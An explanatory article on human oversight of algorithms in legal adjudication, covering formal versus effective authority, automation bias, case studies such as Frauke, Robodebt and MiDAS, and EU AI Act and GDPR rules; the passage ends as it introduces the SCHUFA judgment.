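# Human oversight of automated legal decisions: who decides when algorithms take part in adjudication

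## What does it mean for an algorithm to share in a legal decision?

Adjudication means deciding a dispute or a claim by applying law to facts. Judges adjudicate, and so do officials who rule on pensions or residence permits and arbitrators whom companies hire to settle disputes privately. People in all these roles now use software for part of the work. Some of it only sorts files, while other software scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, predicts who will win, or drafts a full judgment ready to be signed. Those who permit such tools often require that a human stay in charge, a condition usually called human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates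 its decisions and can intervene. Whether anyone is in charge in that sense depends on which parts of a decision the software has taken over.

### The steps of a decision

In an invented case, a landlord sues a former tenant for 3,000 euros, three months' rent. The tenant admits he did not pay, but says in his defence that the heating failed on the first day of those three months and that he emailed the letting agent about it that evening. Under the tenancy statute, also invented, a tenant owes less rent while a flat has a serious defect, provided he has notified the landlord.

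| Step | What the judge has to settle |
|---|---|
| Establish the facts | Did the heating fail, for how long, and did the tenant send the email? |
| Find the law | Which sections of the statute and which earlier rulings deal with defects? |
| Interpret it | Does an email to the agent count as notice to the landlord? |
| Apply it | Was this flat seriously defective, and what share of the rent did the tenant still owe? |
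| Choose the remedy | How much must the tenant pay, with what interest, and may he pay in instalments? |
| Give reasons | How does the judge justify the result to the parties and to a court of appeal? |
| Sign | Who makes the judgment binding? |

Suppose a judge works through all of this, finds the email, accepts it as notice and reduces the rent by 30 per cent. The tenant then owes 2,100 euros. If she had found no valid notice, he would owe the full 3,000, so accepting the email lowers his debt by 900 euros.

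Judges move back and forth between these steps. A judge needs some knowledge of the statute to tell which facts matter, and she may discover while writing her reasons that she cannot justify the result she had in mind. Writing is therefore a way to check the earlier steps as well as report them, and the judge may lose that check when software does the writing.

### Four kinds of system

The oldest kind of system applies fixed rules written in code, so it returns the same answer whenever the same conditions hold. A typical use is calculating the interest on 2,100 euros. Such programs work at the steps of application and remedy, but they also contain an interpretation of the law, because someone had to decide what the legal words mean before coding them. If the programmers let only a registered letter count as notice, every tenant who sent an email loses. Even without artificial intelligence,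 such programs can have large-scale consequences. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the EDPS dates to 2016–2019, matched tax records against the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and the discrepancies often led to debt notices without adequate human review.

A statistical risk score uses records of past cases to estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as reoffend or miss a court date. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced one in 2017 that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending, but officers still made the custody decisions. Such a score estimates a fact and applies no law, and the estimate then bears on the remedy, such as detention or release, or prison or probation. In the rent claim, a score might estimate how likely the tenant is to keep up with instalments.

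Outcome predictors estimate how a court will rule, usually from past rulings, without working through the legal reasoning that connects the facts to the result. *Artificial Intelligence in Court* (2018) reports a week-long contest in October 2017 in which one predictor was 86.6 per cent accurate, against 62.3 per cent for commercial lawyers. Since then, general-purpose language models have become able to give a prediction and a supporting argument in the same answer. Accuracy here means agreement with what past decision-makers did, but a judge's task is to get the law right. These differ when earlier rulings were wrong, or when a case has a feature that the earlier ones lacked.

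Large language models (LLMs) are trained on text and produce answers and drafts by predicting likely words. They can be used at every step of a decision except signing it. A lawyer or judge can have one summarise the file, search for rulings, propose a reading of "notice" and write the reasons. Even a summary affects the outcome, since it leaves things out. LLMs also produce hallucinations, which are false statements or invented sources presented as real. In legal work, these are often citations to rulings that no court gave. The same process generates real and invented citations, so they look alike, and the reader has to look each one up.

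### Formal and effective authority

The person who signs a judgment holds formal authority, the legal power to issue a binding decision. Effective authority is actual influence over the outcome, regardless of who signs. This distinction comes from the economics of firms, where *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separated the right to decide from "real authority", the effective control over decisions. Aghion and Tirole observed that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often rubber-stamp their own divisions' proposals.

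Their model explains why the two kinds of authority separate. A principal has the right to choose a project, and an agent investigates and recommends one. The principal learns enough to judge for herself with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. If the principal is informed, she takes the project she prefers and overrules the agent where they differ. If she is uninformed and the agent is informed, she accepts his proposal, since by choosing alone she might pick something worse. The agent's proposal therefore governs with probability (1 − E)e. The principal's expected payoff is

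E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E),

where B is the value to her of her preferred project, α is the fraction of that value she can expect from the agent's favourite, and g(E) is the cost of informing herself.

Aghion and Tirole's model of authority can be applied to a court by treating the judge as the principal and the software as the agent. If the software returns a usable answer in 90 cases out of 100, and the judge independently studies the file properly in 80 out of 100, the software's answer determines the outcome in 18 cases (0.2 × 0.9). If her caseload grows until she can study only 20 files in 100, it determines the outcome in 72. Her legal powers are the same as before, and she need not have become careless, because in the model an uninformed principal can do no better than accept the agent's proposal. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency both increase the agent's influence.

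The analogy is imperfect. Software has no career to advance, so a gap between its recommendation and the right ruling comes from its data, its design or the aims of whoever built it. A manager with no information and no proposal can leave a project alone, whereas a court has to rule. The principal in the model also knows when she is uninformed, but a judge who has just read a fluent summary may not. Who holds decision authority also affects how much effort people make. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans model an organisation that chooses between a human and an AI as decision-maker. When the organisation needs the human to put effort into understanding the choice, it is more likely to leave the decision with the human, and it may even invest less in making the AI reliable. Applied to courts, this would mean that a better tool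 can weaken a judge's incentive to read the case file.

A judge may also accept too much of an algorithm's output because of automation bias rather than a reasoned choice to save effort. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, or to miss what the machine misses. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, expect it to be worst in high-volume settings, where institutions have the most to gain from software.

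The obvious safeguard is to let people override the system's recommendation, but they may not use that power. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used a program that sorted jobseekers into three categories. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. A low override rate can therefore mean either that the software is nearly always right or that staff are unable to correct its mistakes.

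Delegation means giving another person or a machine a judgment that the law assigns to the decision-maker. It can happen openly, by statute, or through habit, when a judge routinely signs documents without examining them. The EDPS uses the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions influenced by system recommendations, and it advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on such recommendations to treat the system as if it operated on its own. Legal limits on delegation differ between countries. Article 92 of the German constitution, for example, gives judicial power to the courts, and researchers at the University of Münster see that monopoly in danger when decisions are largely shaped by recommendations that are difficult to understand.

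### In, on and over the loop

Engineers and regulators describe the human's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data and acts on it. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each output before it takes effect. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, adds that no decision can go ahead without an affirmative act by the human. In Banks's (2026) *Judges-in-the-loop?*, the human is a judge who looks at each output and decides whether to override it, disregard it or defer to it. With a human on the loop, a person monitors a running system and steps in on exceptions. For example, a court officer might watch a stream of rent judgments and stop those in which the tenant has filed a defence. The human is out of the loop when nobody supervises the system or can override it.

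"Over the loop" has no settled meaning. The PDPC treats it as another name for "on the loop". Darapaneni and colleagues reserve it for someone who sets the objectives and reviews results in bulk, such as a court president who reads quarterly figures on how many tenants lost their cases. The European Commission's page on ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI lists a "human-in-command" approach alongside "in the loop" and "on the loop".

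Darapaneni and colleagues describe a weakness in each position. Case-by-case reviewers begin to rubber-stamp decisions when the volume is high, monitors lose vigilance, and a person who sees only totals learns late that someone has been harmed. None of the labels specifies how much the human knows about the case, which is what effective authority depends on in Aghion and Tirole's model.

### One rent claim, four arrangements

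Return to the landlord and the tenant. The file runs to 140 pages, and the email is on page 96, as a blurred screenshot.

Suppose first that the court uses software only to find documents. The judge searches for "notice of defect", receives a list of twelve pages, reads them, and does everything else herself. She has nearly all the effective authority. But if the program cannot read the screenshot on page 96, it will leave that page off the list, and a judge who trusts the list will hold that the tenant gave no notice and award 3,000 euros. Although the program recommended nothing, its omission cost the tenant 900 euros. The judge could have caught it by reading the whole file or by asking the tenant at the hearing how he had complained.

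Now suppose the software recommends allowing the claim in full and gives it an 88 per cent probability of success. If that figure comes from past rent claims, in most of which the tenant never answered the court's letters, it may describe those claims accurately but be of very little use to the judge when a tenant has turned up with a defence. The judge has to write her own reasons, so she will probably come across the question of notice eventually. Much depends on when she sees the figure. If she has already read the file, she can compare the figure with her own view, but if she reads the file afterwards, she may look only for confirmation. Aghion and Tirole mention thesis examiners who become involved only once the thesis is finished, when they have little choice but to accept it.

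When a language model drafts the judgment, more of the decision shifts from the judge to the model. Suppose the draft mentions the email, treats notice as valid only on paper, and cites a nonexistent ruling in support. Signing it takes a minute, but to depart from it the judge must discover that the ruling is invented, reject the interpretation, work out a reduction and write new reasons. The model has now contributed to six of the seven steps, and the check that came from writing the reasons is lost unless she recreates it. She keeps her formal authority, but how much effective authority she keeps depends on what she does before signing. The parties cannot tell from the text what she did, because it would be identical if she had checked nothing. An expert interviewed by Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German platform on AI, insists that the option of using AI must never become an obligation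 to use it or a compulsion to adopt its proposals. A court administration could create that compulsion without a written rule by counting judgments per week.

Finally, a legislature might let the system issue the judgment itself, binding unless a party appeals within thirty days. Formal authority then also moves from the individual judge to whichever body the statute names as issuer. A judge sees the case only if somebody appeals, so the tenant must spot the mistake himself and decide whether 900 euros are worth the fee and the trouble. Many tenants in his position would pay. On appeal, a judge who hears the claim afresh regains full authority, while one who may correct only plain errors regains less. Still, everyone in this arrangement knows that a machine decided, whereas a judge who signs every draft unread would produce the same results under a human name.

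### Arbitration and international law

A court's power comes from the state, and a defendant has to submit to it, whereas an arbitrator's power comes from the consent of the parties, who agree to be bound and usually have a say in who decides. This gives the parties some room to agree on the use of software as well. Arbitration also makes mistakes harder to undo, because a court can normally annul, or set aside, the arbitrator's binding decision (the award) only for defects such as an unfair procedure. If a hallucinated precedent leads an arbitrator to misread the law, the losing party may be unable to get any court to correct the error.

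Finding the law works differently in international law, which has no parliament. States make treaties by agreement, and they make customary international law through general practice that they accept as law. This acceptance, called *opinio juris*, is a state's belief that its practice is legally required or permitted. A court that uses software to search for a tenancy statute is looking for a text that already exists, but a foreign ministry that adopts a software-generated summary of state practice as its official position adds to that practice. If enough ministries did this, a mistaken summary could become part of the evidence for the rule it misdescribed.

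## Where do machines already take part in deciding legal claims?

Each of the four arrangements in the rent claim has a rough counterpart in a real court or agency. Some American criminal courts consult risk assessment tools, and one arbitration body offers an AI Arbitrator. But software has taken the largest role in claims that are numerous and similar, such as those over late flights, unpaid loans and overpaid benefits. Courts have mostly used it to draft for a judge, or to issue orders that a debtor can stop by objecting. Two benefit agencies, one in Australia and one in Michigan, used it to decide that people owed money, with little or no human review, and both later had to pay people back.

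### Software that drafts for a judge

Frankfurt's local court hears thousands of claims against airlines each year because the city has a major airport. Under EU law, a passenger who arrives very late can usually claim a flat sum that depends on the distance, unless extraordinary circumstances caused the delay. Most of these cases therefore depend on the same few facts, and judges can reuse much of their wording. The justice administration in Hesse, the state that includes Frankfurt, worked with IBM on a program called Frauke, short for the German for "Frankfurt electronic judgment configurator". It extracts details such as the flight number and the length of the delay from the parties' filings and suggests passages from the court's earlier judgments. The judge decides the case, chooses among the passages and edits the result.

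Frauke thus helps establish the facts and give reasons, with a human in the loop in every case. The judge still has to notice when a case differs from similar ones. For example, a technical fault normally does not excuse an airline, but a collision with a bird can. If the software extracts "engine damage" and suggests the usual passage on technical faults, the airline may lose a case it should have won, unless the judge reads far enough to see that a bird caused the damage.

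Frauke began as a pilot, and it is unclear whether Frankfurt's judges now use it routinely. The court received 19,374 air passenger cases in 2025, according to German Association of Judges figures reported in Particle News' *German courts strained by 121000 air passenger claims*. Frauke could help with these cases, but it may have helped with far fewer. Courts may also get relief without software. Cologne's intake fell from about 41,300 cases to 22,491 in a year, a drop almost as large as Frankfurt's whole intake, and the report links this to Lufthansa's efforts to settle claims out of court.

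Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which runs the courts, planned a tool that would write more of the judgment. It developed the tool with the company Chunghwa Telecom for two common crimes, drink-driving and assisting fraud. The developers trained mT5, a 2020 language model far weaker than current ones, on rulings from 1996 to 2021. An unnamed source told the Taipei Times (2023) that criminal judges were each handling 59.67 cases a month, a quarter of them for drink-driving, which meant each judge had about 15 drink-driving judgments to write a month. The source also said that judges liked the preliminary results, which is some evidence that the tool saved effort but very little that its drafts were right.

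Winkler Partners' *Taiwan Courts to Introduce AI-Assisted Judgment Drafting* stressed that judges would still determine the facts, the applicable law and the sentence, and could adopt or modify the AI's draft. However, Welch's *Taiwan’s AI Courts + Taipei Meetup Sept 5* reported that the model could fill in the facts of the crime and compose the rationale for the verdict. Both descriptions can be true only if the judge reaches a view before reading the draft or is willing to rewrite it.

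In September 2023, before the tool came into regular use, the Taiwan Bar Association, the Judicial Reform Foundation and other groups demanded that the Judicial Yuan first explain how AI would help write rulings and how it would prevent mistaken or biased ones. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that the Judicial Yuan was already planning to extend the tool to civil claims over traffic accidents. The Judicial Yuan has since suspended the tool.

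China uses software in its courts on a much larger scale. The term "smart courts" covers many programs, including ones for online filing, transcription, finding similar cases and drafting documents, so no single caseload figure fits them all. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that AI is used nationwide in Chinese criminal justice, including by police, prosecutors, courts and defence lawyers. It also reports that China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings and that training is neither mandatory nor systematic.

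The main rule comes instead from *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a Supreme People's Court policy that took effect nationwide on 8 December 2022. Its principle is that AI only assists judges and may not decide in their place, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use its output only as a reference, and they remain responsible for the decision. The court also calls for ethics committees, compliance reviews and security assessments to contain the risks.

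The policy also promotes the technology it restricts. China Justice Observer's *SPC Issues Policy on AI Judicial Application* lists five uses, including all-round intelligent support for judicial work and relief from administrative tasks. Cao (2022), in *AI assistance to boost efficiency of judicial sector*, reported that the court wanted a competent AI system by 2025 and a better regulated and more effective one by 2030. The assist-only rule settles who has formal authority but not who decides in practice. Some Chinese courts have used software that warns a judge when a planned sentence departs from those in similar cases. The judge is free to ignore the warning, but may find it easier to conform than to explain the difference to a superior.

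### Payment orders without a judge

In 2019, the World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated a story from the magazine *Wired* that Estonia's justice ministry had asked the country's chief data officer to design a robot judge for small claims. The ministry's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) called the *Wired* article misleading and denied that there had been any such project "or even an ambition" for one. The ministry did want to automate procedural steps, including some decisions, and it named one procedure it had in mind.

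That procedure is the order for payment, which Estonia introduced in 2006 for money claims that the debtor is unlikely to dispute. A creditor applies through the national e-File system and states what the debtor owes and why. A single department at Pärnu County Court handles all such applications. The software prepares the documents from the information supplied and tracks the deadlines. If the debtor objects, the claim can continue in ordinary proceedings, where a judge looks at evidence. If the debtor does nothing, the court issues a payment order that the creditor can enforce like a judgment.

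The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026) describes the procedure as semi-automated and still in use in March 2026, for claims of up to 8,000 euros. Humans still handle specific tasks, such as determining whether the court has jurisdiction and making sure the documents reach the debtor. The official description tells the parties that the procedure is expedited, but does not expressly mention that a computer helps produce the initial decision.

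The software applies fixed steps and does not weigh evidence, so "robot judge" is a poor name for it. Nobody else weighs the evidence either unless the debtor objects, and this caused problems with consumer loans. Estonian courts must check whether a consumer lender followed the rules on responsible lending, such as by assessing the borrower's ability to repay, but the payment order procedure has no stage at which a judge could do so. According to ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*, the courts therefore agreed to temporarily stop handling these claims by payment order. Kai Härmand, head of the civil division at Harju District Court, said that the courts were in effect just creating more debtors. A representative of Bigbank, a lender, replied that her bank always checked borrowers' backgrounds, but accepted that some competitors lent money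 without further analysis.

The caseload shows how much work the automated route had been handling. Luha, an analyst at the justice ministry, counted 31,120 payment order matters in 2025, 34.3 per cent fewer than in 2024, a fall of roughly 16,000. Ordinary civil matters rose by only about 2,300, or 6.5 per cent, to 37,538. In *Õigus- ja kohtusüsteemi areng*, a speech to Estonia's judges, Chief Justice Kõve (2026) attributed a considerable part of that increase to consumer credit cases, which made up 34 per cent of contested civil proceedings in 2025. The gap between the fall and the rise suggests that many lenders did not pursue their claims once they would have to prove them, though other kinds of case may also have declined and some lenders may not have sued yet.

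Human review also takes time. Kõve reported that civil claims decided on the merits took 385 days on average in 2025, up from 372 the year before. The consumer credit cases cannot fully explain the increase, since Estonian proceedings had been getting longer for six years. But now that debtors with a good defence get a judge's attention, other people with civil disputes may have to wait a little longer.

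Estonian judges say they still write their own decisions in contested cases. In ERR News' *Estonian court fines plaintiffs over false AI-generated claims*, Kaupo Kruusvee, who chairs Tallinn Administrative Court, said that AI does not draft court decisions "and hopefully never will". But under the official plan for the courts up to 2030, as summarised by the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, AI would help with draft decisions in standardised cases, while judges would keep final responsibility.

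Neighbouring Latvia has gone further. Since 1 July 2026, software there has handled undisputed debts of up to 15,000 euros from the creditor's application to the final order, according to *За вашими долгами идут роботы* (2026), a report on the Latvian news site bb.lv. Latvian courts received more than 205,000 such applications in 2025, about two and a half times as many as in 2023. The creditor enters the debtor's name and personal code, and the program retrieves the address from state registers. The debtor then has 30 days to object or prove payment. If the debtor does not respond, the program generates a decision within seven days of the deadline, and an electronic seal replaces the judge's signature. None of the steps bb.lv describes would need a neural network, although it says the system uses them.

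This is close to the fourth arrangement in the rent claim, in which a judge sees the case only if the defendant acts. Delivery of the notice is therefore crucial. Under the old rules, a Latvian debtor had 14 days to respond, but a registered letter could lie at the post office for up to 30 days, so some people collected their letter after the time to object had run out. The deadline is now longer, which helps, but a debtor who never receives the notice can still lose without any human considering the claim.

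### Robodebt: an average treated as proof

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight and reduces the payment when a person earns money in that fortnight. The tax office usually held only a total for the year or for a longer period of employment. When Robodebt compared this total with the earnings a person had reported and found a discrepancy, the agency asked the person to explain. If the person did not answer or could not produce payslips, the system divided the total evenly among the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

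Suppose a person earns 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing while on benefits for the other 13. The person's annual income is 26,000 dollars. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is 1,000 dollars each, so the person appears to have earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight on benefits.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose, for simplicity, that the full benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight, the first 150 dollars of earnings do not count, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 60 cents. Imputed earnings of 1,000 dollars a fortnight then cut the benefit by 0.6 × 850, or 510 dollars. Over 13 fortnights, this produces a debt of 6,630 dollars for a person who reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

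Averaging can go wrong even if the person claims benefits all year. Under the same rules, someone who earns 2,000 dollars in one fortnight and nothing in the next should receive nothing for the first and 600 dollars for the second. With averaged earnings of 1,000 dollars in both, the entitlement is 90 dollars for each, or 180 in total, and the system records an overpayment of 420. Averaging is reliable only when earnings are steady, and many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work.

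The main fault was therefore in the rule, which the software applied as intended. The agency treated a person's annual total as proof of what they earned in a particular fortnight and left them to prove otherwise, often with payslips several years old. People also had difficulty reaching an official who could help. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian agencies, found in *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System* (2017) that the first letters omitted the telephone number of the team handling these debts.

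Some people appealed and won. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, set aside debts that rested on averaging. The department neither appealed his rulings nor applied his reasoning to other people's debts. Deanna Amato then brought a case in the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that averaged income could not establish that she owed anything. It also stopped raising debts on averages alone, and in 2020 it promised to refund 721 million dollars.

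In the class action *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), the Federal Court found that the government had wrongly claimed about 1.76 billion dollars from some 433,000 people under Robodebt and had collected about 751 million of it. These figures cover the period from 2015, before the fully online version started, to 2019. The court approved a settlement of 112 million dollars. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the proposed use of averaging did not fit the legislation. The commission's findings led to a new legal challenge, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another 475 million dollars in compensation, subject to the court's approval.

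### MiDAS: fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's system went further than Robodebt by automating findings of fraud as well as debt. The state's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The system compared information from claimants with reports from employers. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. A claimant who failed to answer within ten days, or whose answers the program rejected, could receive an automatic finding of fraud.

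MiDAS also used a form of averaging, which a federal appeals court described in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). Michigan employers report wages by the quarter, and the system could spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose a person earns 1,300 dollars a week for five weeks, loses the job and then claims benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter. The employer reports 6,500 dollars, which averages 500 dollars a week over 13 weeks, so the claimant seems to have worked during all eight weeks of the claim without reporting the work.

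A discrepancy of this kind cannot show fraud, which requires intent. The person may have misunderstood a question, or the employer may have made a mistake. Because the program treated silence or a poor answer as sufficient for a finding of fraud, it was applying a legal standard to someone's state of mind as well as comparing figures. After such a finding, Michigan could demand the overpayment back with a penalty of up to four times that amount, then take the money from wages and tax refunds.

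The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The software had made 40,195 of them without human involvement, and the agency reversed 85 per cent of these. Staff had taken some part in the other 22,589, and the agency reversed 44 per cent of those. In total, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70 per cent. The often-quoted error rate of 93 per cent comes from an earlier, partial review of 22,427 automated findings.

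These two groups allow a rare comparison between automated findings and findings with some human involvement. The findings that involved staff were wrong far less often, but nearly half of them were still wrong. The agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, so the gap of 41 percentage points may partly reflect differences between the cases. Staff who started from a fraud alert may also have looked only for confirmation, as a judge might after seeing a prediction before reading the file.

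Many claimants learned of the accusation only when money was missing from their pay or tax refund. By then, the 30-day appeal period had often passed. Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in 2015. The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings later that year, and a 2017 settlement of the case required reviews of past findings. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed people to seek damages if the state had violated their right to due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to respond. The state settled for 20 million dollars, in addition to about 21 million dollars in earlier refunds, and a court gave final approval in January 2024.

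### What it took to reach a human

| System | What the software took over | What brought in a human | How problems came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauke | Extracting facts, suggesting passages | Nothing further: a judge decides each case | By the judge's own reading or an appeal |
| Taiwan's drafting tool | Describing the facts, drafting reasons | Nothing further: a judge adopts or changes the draft | Lawyers objected before regular use |
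| China's smart courts | Research, drafting, comparison with similar cases | Nothing further: the rules reserve the decision for a judge | By the judge's own reading or an appeal |
| Estonian payment orders | Preparing and issuing the order | An objection by the debtor | Judges noticed irresponsible loans |
| Robodebt | Estimating income, raising the debt | Old payslips, a complaint or an appeal | Tribunal rulings, lawsuits, a royal commission |
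| MiDAS | Spotting discrepancies, finding fraud | A timely answer or an appeal | Appeals, lawsuits, the agency's own review |

The Estonian payment order is a court procedure and Robodebt was run by an agency, but they have a good deal in common. In both, a program turns an unproven claim into an enforceable debt if the person doesn't object. They differ in what happens after an objection, and the right to ask for a human protects people much more when asking shifts the burden of proof to the other side. If an Estonian debtor objects, the lender has to bring evidence before a judge to continue. Australians who objected to a Robodebt claim had to find the evidence themselves, and the agency making the claim also decided whether that evidence was good enough.

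Silence is also weak evidence that a claim is correct. Some people stay silent because they owe the money, but others have moved house, do not understand the letter, or cannot face a dispute with the state. Michigan treated unanswered questionnaires as a reason to find fraud, even though many had gone to accounts that nobody was reading. A court that relies on objections to catch errors should therefore find out how many notices reached the right person, and how many claims in a sample of unopposed ones a judge would uphold.

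It matters who notices a problem as well as how many people do. Estonian judges repeatedly saw the same kind of loan and had the authority to stop the procedure for all such loans. Carney could correct only the debts that came before him, while the department that could have stopped Robodebt had a financial reason to continue. Extending his correction to everyone took more than two further years and a case in the Federal Court.

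Robodebt and MiDAS each applied the same rule to thousands of people, so once lawyers had shown that the rule was wrong, the agencies could search for everyone it had affected. A drafting tool's errors would be harder to trace because they would be scattered among individual judgments, each signed by a judge and with its own reasons. An appeal court would see only those that someone had paid to challenge. To find out how often judges miss such errors, a court would have to keep the drafts and compare a sample of them with the case files and the signed judgments.

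## Which decisions does the law reserve for a human?

Most legislators have tried to specify which part of a decision a person must make, and few have banned software from courts. Their approaches differ. The EU's AI Act sorts tools by purpose and attaches duties to the riskier ones. Data protection law gives individuals a right not to be subject to certain decisions that a machine makes alone. Italy's parliament, and the judges who write court policies in England and elsewhere, have reserved certain functions for the judge. These rules can lead to different results when a judge signs a software-written judgment after a quick look.

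### Sorting court tools by purpose

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 8(a) covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, which settles disputes outside the courts. Recital 61, in the Act's preamble, adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duties, and no article of the Act turns this one into a general ban on automated judgments. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that high-risk systems are still permitted.

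Article 6(3) exempts some systems that fall within the list but do not materially influence the outcome. The provider, usually the company that builds the system, must show that it does at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a human has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment;
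- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system that profiles people, by using personal data to evaluate them, can never have the exemption.

The Commission presented its draft on 19 May 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation. The draft is still the most detailed official account of where the law draws the line. The table gives examples from *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page on the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site for the Act.

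| What the tool does | Draft classification | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment or its reasons | High-risk | It interprets the facts and the law and applies one to the other |
| Drafts small-claims decisions or payment orders from templates | High-risk | It is too close to the decision for an exemption |
| Reads the facts, picks precedents and suggests how they apply | High-risk | It assists in the core judicial task |
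| Sorts incoming claims by type | Exempt | The task is procedural or preparatory, unless the tool also advises on admissibility |
| Lists facts in the file that a judge's finished draft does not address | Exempt | It checks completed work, provided it suggests no answers |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence, or finds passages in it | Not covered | It organises material without evaluating it |
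| Transcribes a hearing | Not covered | It records without analysing |

One of the Commission's examples closely resembles Frauke, the Frankfurt program for airline cases. Extracting the facts could be exempt on its own as preparatory work, but the Commission assesses the extraction and the suggested passages together, as one high-risk system. Otherwise a provider could avoid the rules by selling one tool as several modules. The Commission also takes the view that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, so a provider cannot remove the high-risk label by requiring a judge or anyone else to approve the output.

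It also matters whether a judge uses the tool before or after deciding. Rozenberg reports in *Judging AI* that Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, asks Microsoft's Copilot to find internal inconsistencies in each judgment he has finished. He does not always agree with the results, but has clarified his wording because of them. The AI Act does not govern English courts. If it did, a tool built for this purpose would probably be exempt, because the judge has already reached and explained a decision. A tool that wrote paragraphs of the judgment before he had decided would be high-risk.

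Classifying by purpose leaves some gaps. In the invented rent claim, a search tool missed the tenant's email and cost him 900 euros. That tool would fall outside point 8(a) because it only finds passages. The Commission accepts that errors in a transcript may affect someone's fundamental rights, but leaves transcription outside the category.

Another gap is in the Act's definition of an AI system, which requires some capacity to infer outputs from inputs. A program that only carries out rules written entirely by people does not count. Estonia's payment order software applies fixed steps, so the Act's duties may not apply to it, even though the Commission lists AI systems for payment orders as high-risk. A program like Robodebt, which divided an annual income by 26 and was one of the most harmful automated systems a benefit agency has run, would probably fall outside the definition too.

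The relevant purpose is the one the provider intended. A company that sells a general chatbot has not built it for courts, so a judge who privately asks it to draft a ruling is using a product that nobody classified as high-risk. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's responsibilities. That rule suits a justice ministry that adapts a language model for its courts, but it is hard to see how it would work for a judge who types in a single question.

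This kind of private use already happens. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) reports that a South African judge used ChatGPT to reconcile car payments while the country's judiciary was still finalising its draft AI policy.

### What the AI Act requires of the overseer and the court

Article 14 of the Act mainly binds the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help the overseer remain aware of automation bias. These duties do not require the provider to show that overseers catch mistakes.

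Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which here means the court or the justice administration. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Poland's job advisers lacked several of these. The Act sets no minimum time for a judge to review each draft, so a court could appoint a qualified overseer and still give her too many cases.

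The deployer must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them, and under Article 86 they can ask for an explanation of the system's role. In the rent claim, the tenant would learn that software had drafted the judgment.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's AI Omnibus, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force a week before that date. It moved the start for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same date. Systems already in service by then generally don't have to meet the duties until their design changes significantly. But those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification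 of High-Risk AI Systems*. A court that introduces a drafting tool before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design might therefore have until August 2030 to comply.

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Because of the word "solely", an organisation might seem able to avoid the rule by having an employee approve every result. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment.

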